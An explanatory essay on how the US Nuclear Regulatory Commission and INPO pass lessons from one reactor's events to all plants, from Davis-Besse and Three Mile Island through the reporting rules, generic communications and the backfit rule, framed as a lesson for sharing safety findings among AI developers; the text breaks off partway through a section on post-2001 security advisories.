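# How the NRC and INPO spread one reactor's lessons to every reactor, and what this shows for AI developers

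## Reactors, their regulator and the lesson of Three Mile Island

The United States has more than ninety commercial power reactors at dozens of plants, and two organisations carry the lessons of a failure at one plant to the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, sends public notices about safety problems to the companies it regulates. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that those companies set up and pay for, circulates confidential event reports among its members and evaluates how well they run their plants. Both arrangements took their present shape after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which repeated, with far worse results, an event at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier. They interest people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because a danger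 discovered at one AI company may well exist at its competitors too.

### Licences and shared faults

A reactor licence is federal permission to run a particular reactor at a specific site, and the company that holds it is the licensee. The licence sets technical limits, such as those on temperature and pressure, and specifies which safety equipment must be in working order. The licensee must also follow the NRC's general regulations and report certain events to the agency. The NRC took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in 1975. It reviews a design before granting a licence, stations inspectors at the plants, and can fine a licensee. It can also issue a binding order that changes, suspends or revokes a licence or requires a specific action. The licensee runs the reactor and remains responsible for operating it safely.

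The NRC licenses each reactor separately, but reactors often share faults. Four manufacturers (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox) supplied nearly all the reactors now running in the country. Utilities that bought from the same manufacturer got similar valves, safety analyses, and emergency advice, so a mistake in any of these reached all of that manufacturer's customers.

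Other faults have little to do with who built the reactor. In *Nuclear (Information) Power*, Dave Lochbaum (2016) describes repeated failures in underground power cables. Manufacturers had qualified many of the cables for 40 years of service, but water leaked into the conduits and trenches and the insulation failed early. Any plant with cables buried in wet ground could have the same problem. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also describes cracked control rods that workers discovered at a plant abroad. The cracks let boron, which absorbs neutrons and so restrains the chain reaction, leach out of the rods. The plant was a boiling water reactor, and the NRC passed the finding to American owners of that type.

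Still, no two American plants are quite alike, because separate engineering firms designed much of what surrounds each reactor, often including the control room. Someone therefore has to decide whether a problem at one site is likely to exist at others. Regulators call this the judgement of generic applicability. It relies on operating experience, which is the record of events, failures and near misses. The fleet is the whole set of reactors to which a finding might apply.

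### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the second unit at Three Mile Island both had pressurized water reactors from Babcock & Wilcox. In these reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel without boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water and partly of steam, keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of it opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close when the pressure drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor's cooling water escapes through it, causing what engineers call a small-break loss-of-coolant accident. Operators can stop the leak by shutting a second valve, the block valve. Pumps also start automatically to force fresh water into the system, a function called high-pressure injection.

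Operators had no direct reading of how much water covered the fuel, so they relied on the water level in the pressurizer. When water leaks from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes more water up into the pressurizer. The level therefore rises while the reactor is losing water. Operators had learned to worry about the pressurizer filling completely ("going solid"), so a rising level gave them a reason to reduce the injection of water when the fuel needed it.

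This is roughly what happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977. The relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the pressurizer level rose. The operators interfered with the high-pressure injection, apparently because they trusted the level. The crew closed the block valve about twenty minutes after the relief valve stuck, and the event ended without serious consequences. The fullest official account is in the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. President Carter appointed the commission in 1979 under the mathematician John Kemeny.

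Accounts differ on how much credit the operators deserve. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9*, writes that they recognised the conflicting indications and stopped the journey to disaster. The Kemeny Commission dwells on their mistake with the injection. Both descriptions can be right, since the crew erred and then recovered, but the mistake was the part that other plants needed to hear about. The recovery also owed something to luck: the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat than it would have on an ordinary day. (Davis-Besse gave the industry a second fright in 2002, when workers found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of its reactor vessel.)

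### Who knew, and where the warning stopped

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither sent utilities any information that called attention to what operators ought to do in such a case. The Kemeny Commission traced three separate warnings that got part of the way and no further:

- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote an internal memorandum more than a year before Three Mile Island. Had the same thing happened at full power, he argued, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged. The manufacturer did not pass the warning on to its customers.
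- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to take the wrong action in an incident of this type. The NRC did not notify utilities.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, worked out the puzzle of a rising pressurizer level and falling pressure, also more than a year ahead of the accident. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the agency. Again nobody told the utilities.

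The manufacturer, the regulator and the regulator's own advisers had the analysis, but the people in the control room at Three Mile Island did not. After an incident at the plant in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the layout of the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

The warnings went nowhere partly because the NRC was preparing for a different accident. Its licensing reviews concentrated on large breaks, the sudden rupture of a big pipe, and paid little attention to small ones. The commission thought this hard to excuse, because a 1974 federal study, WASH-1400, had already shown that small breaks were much more likely than the large ones the NRC designed against and could end just as badly. The commission estimated from the study's figures that the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400-odd reactor-years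 its plants had already run. The NRC had made no systematic use of the study in its design reviews.

*Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident, similarly concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important. The agency already had a programme for sending safety notices to every plant, as Lochbaum points out in his 2016 article, so it could have sent a warning about the Davis-Besse event at trivial cost. The failure came earlier, when somebody had to judge whether an event at one plant mattered to the others.

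### March 1979

On 28 March 1979 the relief valve at Three Mile Island's second unit opened as designed but then failed to close. A light on the control panel seemed to show that it had closed, but the light only indicated that the control system had sent the valve a signal. The plant's written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that water would keep escaping until someone shut the block valve. High-pressure injection came on automatically, but the operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

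The leak lasted for more than two hours. Over 100 alarms sounded early on, and operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Much of the core was out of water for long stretches of the day. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, but it could not yet tell how much fuel had melted. Workers who got inside the vessel in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted.

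Very little of the most worrying radioactive material escaped. The commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine were released, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system. But the accident was expensive. A study for the commission estimated the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the utility could repair the reactor. The commission expected the cost to be significantly higher if the reactor could not be repaired, and the reactor never ran again.

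Lochbaum, writing in 2013, says only that a warning might have prevented this, which seems about right. The commission's findings give some support to a stronger claim, because it concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not throttled the injection pumps. A short instruction not to throttle them because of the pressurizer level would have addressed this decisive error. But the commission also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a confusing control room, and a warning alone would have fixed none of these. For a warning to change what the operators did, the utility would have had to rewrite its procedures and drill its crews.

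### Two answers

The NRC responded by strengthening its generic communications, the notices it sends to a whole class of licensees at once, which it had neglected. According to Lochbaum, the agency expanded the programme, shortened the time between an event and the notice about it, and lowered the threshold an event had to meet before staff would share it. The lower threshold most directly addressed the failure of 1977 and 1978, when the agency had the information but its staff screened it out as unimportant. The agency also set up an office to look for patterns in operating data from all plants.

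The industry responded by setting up INPO. According to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, the utilities' chief executives recognised that they could deal with problems of regulation and plant performance better together than individually. The accident would have made this clear, because it happened to one company but all of them had to answer for it.

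It is less clear who proposed INPO. The history page *our history* presents it as a response to the Kemeny Commission's recommendations and dates its formal establishment to December 1979. But an early account in a National Academies publication attributes the recommendation to an industry committee on the follow-up to Three Mile Island, chaired by Byron Lee of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison. An industry-appointed steering committee then guided the new institute. Reliabilityweb adds that INPO was incorporated before the commission's final report. The utilities were acting to protect themselves while a presidential inquiry was under way. Most likely, they already had the plan, and the commission's report gave it weight and urgency.

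INPO collects reports of trouble at one plant and shares them with the other owners, much as the NRC does. Lochbaum writes that INPO, unlike the NRC, also collects solutions that worked and shares them as good practice. It keeps its reports confidential and sends teams to evaluate members' plants. Camacho writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member, although several nuclear startups are balking at joining. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the industry created an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place traces INPO to the Three Mile Island accident and the World Association to Chernobyl.

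### The terms on the AI side

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, reason and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction. The term does not imply that anyone has licensed these companies to train them.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands or without human control. Testers might ask it to break into a computer network built for the test, or to solve the practical problems that someone making a biological weapon would face. Success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools to bring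 it out.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with little training substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The developer runs its evaluations and decides from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop some activity until a stated condition holds, most often until adequate safeguards are in place. Pausing a model's public release is a much smaller step than pausing its training, and the developer may be the only judge of whether its condition holds. Reactor licences similarly require a plant to shut down if certain safety equipment fails and the licensee cannot restore it within a set time, but this rule does not require other plants to shut down.

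A single-site finding is an event, defect or threshold crossing that comes to light at one plant or one developer. The question is how such a finding becomes a duty for everyone. In 1978 the regulator had a good analysis of the stuck valve. But to protect Three Mile Island, someone still had to decide that the analysis applied there and send it, the utility had to change what its operators did, and someone outside the utility had to check that it had. For AI, a further question is whether the duty could include stopping work at companies where nothing has yet gone wrong.

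## From one plant's event to a notice to every plant

The NRC has to know about an event before it can warn other plants, so federal rules require plants and their suppliers to report certain events and defects, the most serious within an hour. NRC staff sort the reports, look further into the few that seem serious or likely to recur elsewhere, and decide whether to send every plant a notice and, if so, what kind.

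### What plants and suppliers must report

Most reports reach the NRC under three rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 50.72 requires a telephone call soon after an event at an operating reactor, and Section 50.73 requires a written report later. Part 21 requires suppliers as well as licensees to report defects in safety equipment.

Licensees must report more serious events sooner. A licensee that declares an emergency must notify the NRC within an hour. It has four hours if, for example, a running reactor shuts down automatically or emergency cooling water enters the reactor in response to a genuine signal. It has eight hours for other matters, such as discovering that a safety system could not have done its job. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would require a call within four hours today because high-pressure injection started automatically.

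The caller often does not know the cause yet. The licensee explains it in a written licensee event report, due within 60 days of the event's discovery. The report describes what happened and why, assesses the consequences for safety, and sets out what the licensee will do to prevent a repeat. It must also identify the maker and model of any component that failed and mention similar earlier events at the same plant. The NRC, rather than the licensee, is responsible for working out whether other companies' plants share the weakness, and its staff can start with the failed component's maker and model.

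The NRC's *Procedures for Handling Deficiency Reports* (2025) explains that Part 21 requires licensees and vendors to report defects, or failures to comply with the regulations, that could create a substantial safety hazard. A companion rule, section 50.55(e), does the same for plants under construction. The rules cover defects in "basic components", which are roughly the parts a plant relies on for safety, along with safety-related services such as design and analysis. A supplier may have sold the same relay to a dozen plants, so a defect in it could affect all of them.

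Part 21 is slower than the telephone rule. More than two months can pass between when a company finds a deviation and when it first notifies the NRC. The company normally has 60 days to evaluate whether the deviation is a reportable defect. Its staff then have five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing.

Sometimes a supplier cannot evaluate a deviation because it does not know what its customers use the part for. It then has five working days to inform the purchasers, who must evaluate the deviation themselves. Under these rules, this is the only way a warning goes directly from the company that found the problem to the plants that may have it, without a decision by the NRC. Babcock & Wilcox had such a warning in its files before the Three Mile Island accident and did not send it to its customers.

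The NRC posts the reports on its website, except for sensitive material. An engineer at one plant can therefore read about a defect at another before the agency has finished assessing it, but only if they look for the report.

### Deciding which reports matter elsewhere

NRC staff sort the reports under an internal instruction, *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019). NRR is the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which oversees power reactors. The NRC gave this revision a certification date of October 2024, so it is due for review, but it is still the fullest description of how the screening works.

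The Operating Experience Clearinghouse, a team drawn from several offices, meets regularly to review the three kinds of report, along with inspection findings, foreign event reports, INPO documents and whatever comes up in daily calls with the NRC's regional offices. Individual staff members can also bring it their concerns, an option that the NRC official who worried about stuck valves in January 1978 didn't have.

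The team sorts each item into one of two levels. Level 1 items appear neither significant for safety nor generic. Staff email these to colleagues who work on the subject, and usually no further action follows. Level 2 items may be significant for safety, generic, or both, and they get further evaluation.

The main numerical criterion for Level 2 is a chance of core damage of at least one in a million, which staff estimate in two ways. For an event, such as a loss of outside power, they estimate the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core. For a hidden fault, such as a pump that would not have started, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it existed.

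The second calculation multiplies the increase in the frequency of core damage by how long the fault lasts. Suppose a broken pump raises that frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year. If it stays broken for four days, the added probability of core damage is 0.0001 × 4/365, or about 1.1 in a million, which is just enough for Level 2. If the plant repairs it after three days, the added probability is about 0.8 in a million, which is too low for Level 2 on this measure.

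Several other numbers can also put an item in Level 2:

- an increase of at least 1 in 10 million per year in the frequency of a large early release, meaning an escape of radioactive material before people nearby could get away
- an inspection finding of white, yellow or red (green is the lowest of the four colours)
- a violation of severity level III or worse
- a rating of 1 or more on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs to 7

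An event that ended well may score low on all of these and still hold a lesson, so the instruction adds sixteen qualitative grounds. They include operator errors that substantially affected safety, a plant that responded unexpectedly, a new kind of failure, a pattern of similar events and a counterfeit part. A subject expert can also ask for a Level 2 screen. An accident in aviation or the chemical industry can qualify too, if there is something to learn from it.

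The 1977 event at Davis-Besse would meet at least two of these criteria, the operators' error and the plant's unexpected response. On paper, then, they would cover the event that the NRC passed over in 1978. But the criteria are only guidance that the team "should consider", and if its members disagree, the leader takes a poll.

If the team lacks the information to decide on an item, it puts the item in Level 1, marks it "continue to follow" and screens it again when more information is available, such as the plant's finished analysis of the cause. The team may also leave an item in Level 1 because another NRC programme is already dealing with it. Both practices are sensible ways to save effort, but they could lose a warning if nobody reopens the file when the analysis arrives, or if the other programme looks only at the plant where the event happened.

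Generic applicability, or whether other plants have the same problem, is harder to judge than significance. The instruction includes numerical measures of significance but no comparable test for applicability. When staff cannot tell whether a reported defect affects other plants, the 2025 procedures have the coordinator ask the licensee or vendor how far the problem extends. The answer will usually depend on facts such as who else bought the part, who uses the same procedure, or whose cables run through wet ground. No formula can replace these facts, and the agency often has to get them from companies.

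A Level 2 item normally gets an issue manager, who works out with technical staff what the event means for safety and how many plants it could affect. The manager then writes a memorandum with recommendations, and a branch chief decides whether to adopt them. Staff can write up the event for their own inspectors, add it to what inspectors sample at other plants, send the industry a generic communication, demand written answers or seek an order. In rare cases they recommend a new rule. The manager can also recommend doing nothing further, but must explain why.

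An event too minor to reach Level 2 on its own can still matter as part of a series. Technical review groups, each led by a specialist, periodically search the reports in their field for trends, and a separate analysis team groups similar events. Only this part of the process could find a problem that causes minor trouble at ten plants without causing a serious event at any of them.

The NRC aims to screen and pass on more than 90 percent of operating experience within 10 days, and all of it within 30. These targets cover only the sorting, and the instruction sets no deadline for the evaluation, the branch chief's decision or the notice to the fleet, the stages where the warnings of 1977 and 1978 stopped.

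### The four kinds of notice

If staff decide to write to the industry, they have four forms to choose from: the bulletin, the generic letter, the regulatory issue summary and the information notice. In its directive on the programme, the NRC (2009) defines each by what staff may and may not do with it. The NRC issued a newer edition of the directive in March 2018, but the definitions on its web pages remain close to these:

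- A bulletin requests action, information or both on a significant issue that also has great urgency. Licensees must reply in writing. Staff may not use a bulletin to request long-term action, or to require any action or commitment (a promise by the licensee to do something).
- A generic letter requests action, information or both on a technical issue, routine or newly emerging, that affects a class of licensees. Licensees must again reply in writing. Staff may not use the letter to require commitments.
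- A regulatory issue summary tells the industry about NRC positions, procedures or opportunities for regulatory relief. It may invite licensees to volunteer information or join a pilot programme, but it makes no other request.
- An information notice passes on recent operating experience or the results of research. The NRC expects licensees to review it for applicability to their own plants and to consider action to avoid similar problems. Staff may not use it to convey or imply a requirement, interpret a regulation, or request information or action.

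A licensee must answer a bulletin, but the bulletin can only request the action it describes. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) points out that requiring the action takes a binding instrument such as an order.

| | Bulletin | Generic letter | Regulatory issue summary | Information notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Great | Usually routine, sometimes emerging | Low | Recent experience, no set urgency |
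| Written reply | Required | Required | Voluntary, if sought at all | None |
| Action requested | Yes, if needed, but short-term only | Yes, if needed | Voluntary only | No, but licensees should review it and consider action |
| Public comment before issue | No | Yes, at least 30 days | Sometimes | No |
| Internal review committee | Always, but sometimes after issue | Always, before issue | Usually informal, none for routine business | Not required |
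| Who approves drafting | Office director level | Office director level | Usually division director level | Branch chief |

The NRC's *Generic Communications Program* page lists two older types of communication as discontinued. Circulars dealt with safety, safeguards or environmental issues and needed no reply. Administrative letters carried non-technical information or voluntary administrative requests.

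NRC documents do not quite agree on generic letters. *Generic Communication Products*, an undated NRC summary, calls them routine, rules out sending one without first talking to the industry and the public, and says that they typically do not invoke the agency's power to demand an answer under section 50.54(f). The 2009 directive lets staff skip extensive discussion if a risk-significant compliance problem needs prompt attention, and it requires a written response. The NRC's index page, *Generic Letters*, also describes the response as required. The summary is probably the oldest of the three, since it explains that the programme no longer uses administrative letters. The table therefore follows the other two.

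The present scheme dates from 1999, when the NRC introduced the regulatory issue summary. In announcing the change, the NRC quoted a 1998 complaint from the Senate Committee on Appropriations about "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow". The committee worried that the agency was imposing requirements by letter without going through the legal steps. The summary made sense as part of the answer because it contains no requests, so staff could use it to explain a position without seeming to demand anything.

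The NRC seems to have kept narrowing what a regulatory issue summary can do. In 2009 staff could use one to communicate the agency's endorsement of industry guidance. The NRC's current page, *Regulatory Issue Summaries*, defines them as able to communicate "previous" endorsements, which suggests that the endorsement itself now has to happen elsewhere.

In 2005 the Inspector General found that the NRC's security office was sending out advisories outside the programme because its managers thought the formal process took too long. The auditors objected that these advisories were missing the usual reviews and might not meet regulatory requirements. Both concerns were reasonable, since information about a threat loses its value quickly, but nobody outside the office was checking what it asked licensees to do. Two of the six kinds of communication covered by the 2009 directive are security advisories,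 and a division director in the security office can approve work on either.

### The price of asking for something

The forms differ a good deal in how many people must approve a notice before it goes out. An information notice needs a branch chief's approval to start but no formal review by office management, because the NRC isn't requesting anything. The two forms the NRC uses to make requests need approval at the office director level before reviews begin.

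A generic letter has the longest route. The draft goes to the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior NRC staff who check that a notice does not add a new requirement without the justification required by the backfit rule. An expert advisory committee can ask for a briefing. Staff then publish the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, and preferably 60, and may hold a public meeting. They answer the comments, revise the draft, take it back to both committees and inform the NRC's commissioners. Staff can ask to skip the first visit to either committee, but not the second. The review committee was still active in 2025, when it produced an annual report that appears in the NRC's *Combined Index of Related Commission Documents for 2025* (2025).

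A bulletin avoids most of this delay because staff issue it without public comment, and the two committees and the commissioners can review it afterwards. This lets the agency make a quick request to every plant, provided senior managers call the matter urgent and the request is for short-term action. A serious but slow-moving problem has to go through the longer process. That seems reasonable for something like ageing equipment, but it depends on staff recognising early which kind of problem they have.

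Even a regulatory issue summary, which cannot require anything, can take years. The NRC (2026) published its first summary of 2026 after asking for public comment on it in 2020 and again in 2022. That is an extreme case, and the delay may have had more to do with the subject than with the type of document.

In the 2004 fiscal year, the reactor office spent $43,000 and used the equivalent of about six full-time staff on generic communications and compliance work, according to the Inspector General. These figures leave out the offices for nuclear materials and security, which did not track their spending separately, and the engineers at each plant who have to read and act on the communications. But they suggest that telling every plant about a problem takes far less money and staff time than finding out whether the problem is real and fixing it.

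### Three notices in practice

A 2012 bulletin is the clearest example, because the NRC had already covered the same event in an information notice. On 30 January 2012 an insulator failed in the equipment connecting Unit 2 of the Byron plant in Illinois to the grid. Grid power arrives on three conductors, or phases, and the plant lost one of them. Its protective devices were designed to detect a complete loss of power and did not detect a partial one. The reactor shut down, but the safety equipment stayed connected to a supply that could not run its motors properly. After about eight minutes the operators worked out what was wrong and disconnected the plant from the grid by hand, and the emergency diesel generators took over.

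The weakness was in the design of the electrical protection, and other plants had been designed on the same assumption. In March the NRC issued Information Notice 2012-03, which described the event, and left each licensee to consider whether it had the same problem. In July it issued Bulletin 2012-01, which required licensees to explain in writing within 90 days how their electrical systems would detect and respond to the loss of a single phase. The bulletin did not require them to modify those systems.

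The information notice and the bulletin share a title, *Design Vulnerability in Electric Power System*, and much of their content, but only the bulletin required licensees to answer on the record. If a licensee did nothing after the notice, the NRC would not necessarily have known. The notice came about a month after the event and the bulletin almost six months after. Even though a bulletin is the fast form of request, meant for matters of "great urgency", this one took much longer to issue than the notice, which requested nothing.

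Generic Letter 2016-01 dealt with a slower problem. Plants store used fuel in deep pools of water, and many place panels containing boron between the fuel assemblies to prevent a chain reaction. Some of these materials had degraded over the years. The NRC asked licensees to describe the materials they relied on and how they monitored them, so that it could judge whether the pools still met the rules. A generic letter suited this request because no single accident had prompted it and the NRC did not need answers immediately.

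The NRC's *Information Notices* (2026) lists a recent notice, IN 26-01 of 9 January 2026, on the degradation of a carbon-fibre composite that plants use to repair pipes. Plants that have used the composite should check whether their repairs are at risk, and the rest can set the notice aside. No plant has to tell the NRC how it responded. This is probably enough for a material that only some plants use, as long as those plants take the review seriously.

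The NRC issued the medical notice because it also licenses hospitals and fuel factories. It sends notices to them through the same programme, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10* explains.

### How many the NRC sends

The agency now issues few generic communications. The NRC's *Information Notices* (2025) lists six for the year, and the 2026 index listed two by mid-February. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2025) lists five. The agency issued no generic letters from 2017 to 2022, and none in 16 of the 23 years from 2000 to 2022. Bulletins were once much more common. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 11 new ones and 7 supplements in the index for 1988.

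The titles are more telling than the totals. None of the six information notices of 2025 appears to be about a particular event at a reactor:

- One described lessons from NRC inspections of how plants approve ordinary commercial parts for safety use.
- One gave lessons from using an alternative to part of an engineering code.
- One concerned alternatives to normal quality assurance in pressing circumstances.
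- Two dealt with legislation, the ADVANCE Act and the REAL ID Act.
- One reported medical events in which tiny radioactive spheres for treating patients ended up in the stomach or gut.

The first two clearly pass on experience from the field, and so does the medical notice, for a different set of licensees. The notices on legislation have little to do with the reason the NRC strengthened the programme after Three Mile Island. The regulatory issue summaries of 2025 were more routine still. Two of the five covered how the agency would deal with people during and after that autumn's lapse in government funding, and the others covered examination schedules, plans to raise reactors' power output, and discussions before licence applications.

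The counts don't show why they are so low. Reactors may have fewer surprises after decades of operation. The NRC may be using other channels, such as the write-ups it sends its inspectors, or relying on INPO to tell the plants. Or its staff may again be screening out events that other plants ought to hear about. The comparison with 1988 is especially weak because the industry was still absorbing the lessons of Three Mile Island then, and many reactors were new. The years without generic letters are consistent with how much work a generic letter takes, since staff have good reason to get the same information by telephone or at a public meeting when they can.

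### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The notice programme itself has changed little. In December 2025 the NRC updated its procedures for defect reports, removing obsolete steps and matching the wording to the regulations, but it kept the same report categories and division of responsibilities. The definitions of the four notices stayed largely the same.

Larger changes may come to the reporting rules that feed the programme. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reform its regulations, and the agency began publishing many proposals in 2026. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) shows that the proposal on licensing very small reactors would affect Part 21, among many other parts. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) describes another that would rework the physical security rules, including those on event notifications, and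 replace prescriptive requirements with criteria based on performance and risk. On 1 July the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures that would amend Part 50, which contains both main event reporting rules. According to Power Magazine, the package's targets include emergency preparedness, quality assurance and licence renewal.

The NRC can amend a part of its regulations without changing every section, so the telephone rule may well stay as it is. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) included the worksheet for reactor event notifications in a routine paperwork notice, which suggests that it expected plants to keep calling. But in any reform, the reporting rules deserve more attention than the notices, because if the NRC raised the threshold for a report, some events would never reach the Clearinghouse, and its staff could not judge whether they mattered to other plants.

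## When a request becomes an obligation

In 2005 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General warned in a draft report that the agency might be unable to "enforce" actions it had requested or required in generic communications, its notices to licensees. NRC staff objected to the word because these notices "do not impose enforceable requirements to perform actions". The Office changed "enforce" to "pursue" and agreed that only a binding instrument, such as an order, can make an action mandatory.

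A licensee must answer an NRC bulletin but can legally decline the inspections or repairs that the bulletin requests, a distinction people outside the agency easily miss.

### The steps between a notice and a rule

| Step | What the licensee must do | What it risks by not doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Nothing, though the NRC expects a review | No penalty for ignoring the notice, but the licensee still answers for any breach of an existing rule |
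| Request for action | Nothing beyond replying | More questions, an inspection or an order |
| Section 50.54(f) demand | Answer in writing under oath | Breach of a licence condition, and possible prosecution if the answer is knowingly false |
| Commitment | Keep its own written promise, which is not a legal requirement in itself | The NRC can impose the promised change without a cost test |
| Order | Whatever the order specifies, which can include shutting down | Fines, loss of the licence, and criminal penalties for wilful breach |
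| Rule | Whatever the rule specifies, for every licensee it covers | The same as for an order |

The binding steps get their force from the licence. Section 50.54 of the regulations, as given in the current eCFR (the government's online edition), sets standard conditions for every power reactor's operating licence. The licence is subject to all the NRC's rules and orders, and the agency can modify, suspend or revoke it for cause. A company that defies an order therefore risks losing its permission to run the plant. The NRC's *Part Index* also lists sections on violations and criminal penalties.

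Under paragraph (f) of the same section, the NRC can require a licensee, at any time before its licence expires, to submit written statements, signed under oath or affirmation, so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Every bulletin invokes this power. A licensee that declines to do what a bulletin requests must therefore, in effect, state its refusal under oath in a document that the NRC may use to decide what happens to its licence. This is probably a large part of why licensees take the requests seriously. The European Commission has a comparable power to demand information from AI developers.

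The NRC has to justify most of these demands. Before sending one, staff must write down their reasons and show that the potential importance for safety warrants the work of answering. The executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official, or a deputy must approve this justification. Staff can skip these steps if they only want to verify that a plant complies with requirements that already apply to it, which makes asking about an existing rule a little easier than asking about a danger that no rule covers. The eCFR's *Information requests* shows that the NRC has kept both the power to demand information and this exemption in Part 53, its newest licensing framework.

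The NRC lets staff use a bulletin or generic letter to request a new commitment from a licensee, such as a promise to inspect certain pipes at every refuelling. Breaking the promise is not by itself a breach of the licence, unless the NRC has written the promise into the licence. But the agency can force a licensee to conform to its own written commitments without showing that the benefit is worth the cost. A licensee that makes a promise to satisfy a bulletin therefore gives up some of its legal protection, so it has good reason to word the promise carefully.

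This works only if somebody at the NRC reads the answers and keeps track of them. In 2005 the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the programme stopped tracking a notice once it went out. Each plant's project manager then decided how to follow it up, and could use any of at least four separate databases or none. To find out how the fleet had responded to a particular bulletin, a senior manager would have had to collect the information from many people. The auditors recommended tracking every notice until staff closed it, and the 2009 directive made the reactor office responsible for an agency-wide tracking system.

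### The backfit test

The backfit rule, Section 50.109, limits when the NRC can require changes to the equipment, design, procedures or organisation of a plant that already has its licence. The NRC cannot issue an order or a rule just because it thinks a change would make plants safer. The backfit rule covers changes that result from a new or amended regulation or from a new staff interpretation of an existing one. If it did not cover new interpretations, staff could tighten the requirements by announcing that a regulation had always meant something stricter.

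According to the eCFR's *Backfitting*, the NRC must normally find both of the following before it imposes a change:

- The change would bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety, or of the common defence and security.
- The increase in protection justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant in question.

A change fails this test if its benefit is slight, however cheap it is, or if its cost is out of proportion to its benefit. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". Staff must write an analysis that considers, where relevant, the risk to the public of a radioactive release, the radiation dose to the plant's workers, the cost of installation and downtime, and the NRC's workload. They also consider whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run. Even when they have decided that a problem exists across the fleet,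 they consider whether differences in plant type, design or age would make the change less useful at some plants.

The test has two kinds of exception. Under the compliance exception, the NRC can impose whatever a plant needs to meet its licence, the rules, an order or its own written commitments. Under the adequate protection exceptions, it can impose whatever a plant needs to reach the minimum level of safety, and it can also define or redefine that minimum. The NRC can consider cost here only when choosing between two ways of reaching the same level. If it finds that a change is necessary for adequate protection, it must require that change.

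Staff who use an exception have to document why it applies, though they can do this afterwards if plants need to act immediately. But a change justified by its costs and benefits always needs its analysis first. The Inspector General's auditors pointed out that the rule has no exception for security.

The rule does not define "adequate protection", so the commissioners decide what level of safety is adequate. That decision determines whether the cost test applies.

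The Committee to Review Generic Requirements helps ensure that the NRC follows the backfit rule. It advises the executive director for operations, who approves every backfit analysis or designates someone to do so. The committee's work also covers nonbinding documents. The NRC reviews a bulletin's request for action under the backfit rule even though licensees can refuse the request, and the committee's staff check draft regulatory issue summaries for language that could be mistaken for a backfit.

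The committee reviews changes that staff propose, but its duties do not include identifying changes that staff should have proposed and didn't. The NRC's failure over the stuck valve in 1978 was an omission of this kind.

### Sixty-five security advisories

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the NRC tried to go faster than these reviews allowed. Before then it had occasionally sent licensees threat advisories, which only passed on information. In the weeks after the attacks it sent many more, and in October 2001 it introduced a second form, the safeguards advisory, for security weaknesses and other urgent matters. In April 2002 the NRC set up a security office, which began work before it had written its procedures.

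By late January 2005 the agency had sent at least 65 advisories of both kinds. The count may be low, because the security office had no complete log and did not number them. The NRC Office of the Inspector General read the 65 and found that 25 only gave information. The other 40, or 62 percent, did something more. Some did several things at once:

- 40 percent of the 65 requested action.
- 25 percent requested information.
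- 14 percent contained what looked like requirements.
- 12 percent contained regulatory guidance.

(The audit's chart puts the information-only share at 42 percent, but 25 out of 65 is 38 percent, the figure in its text.)

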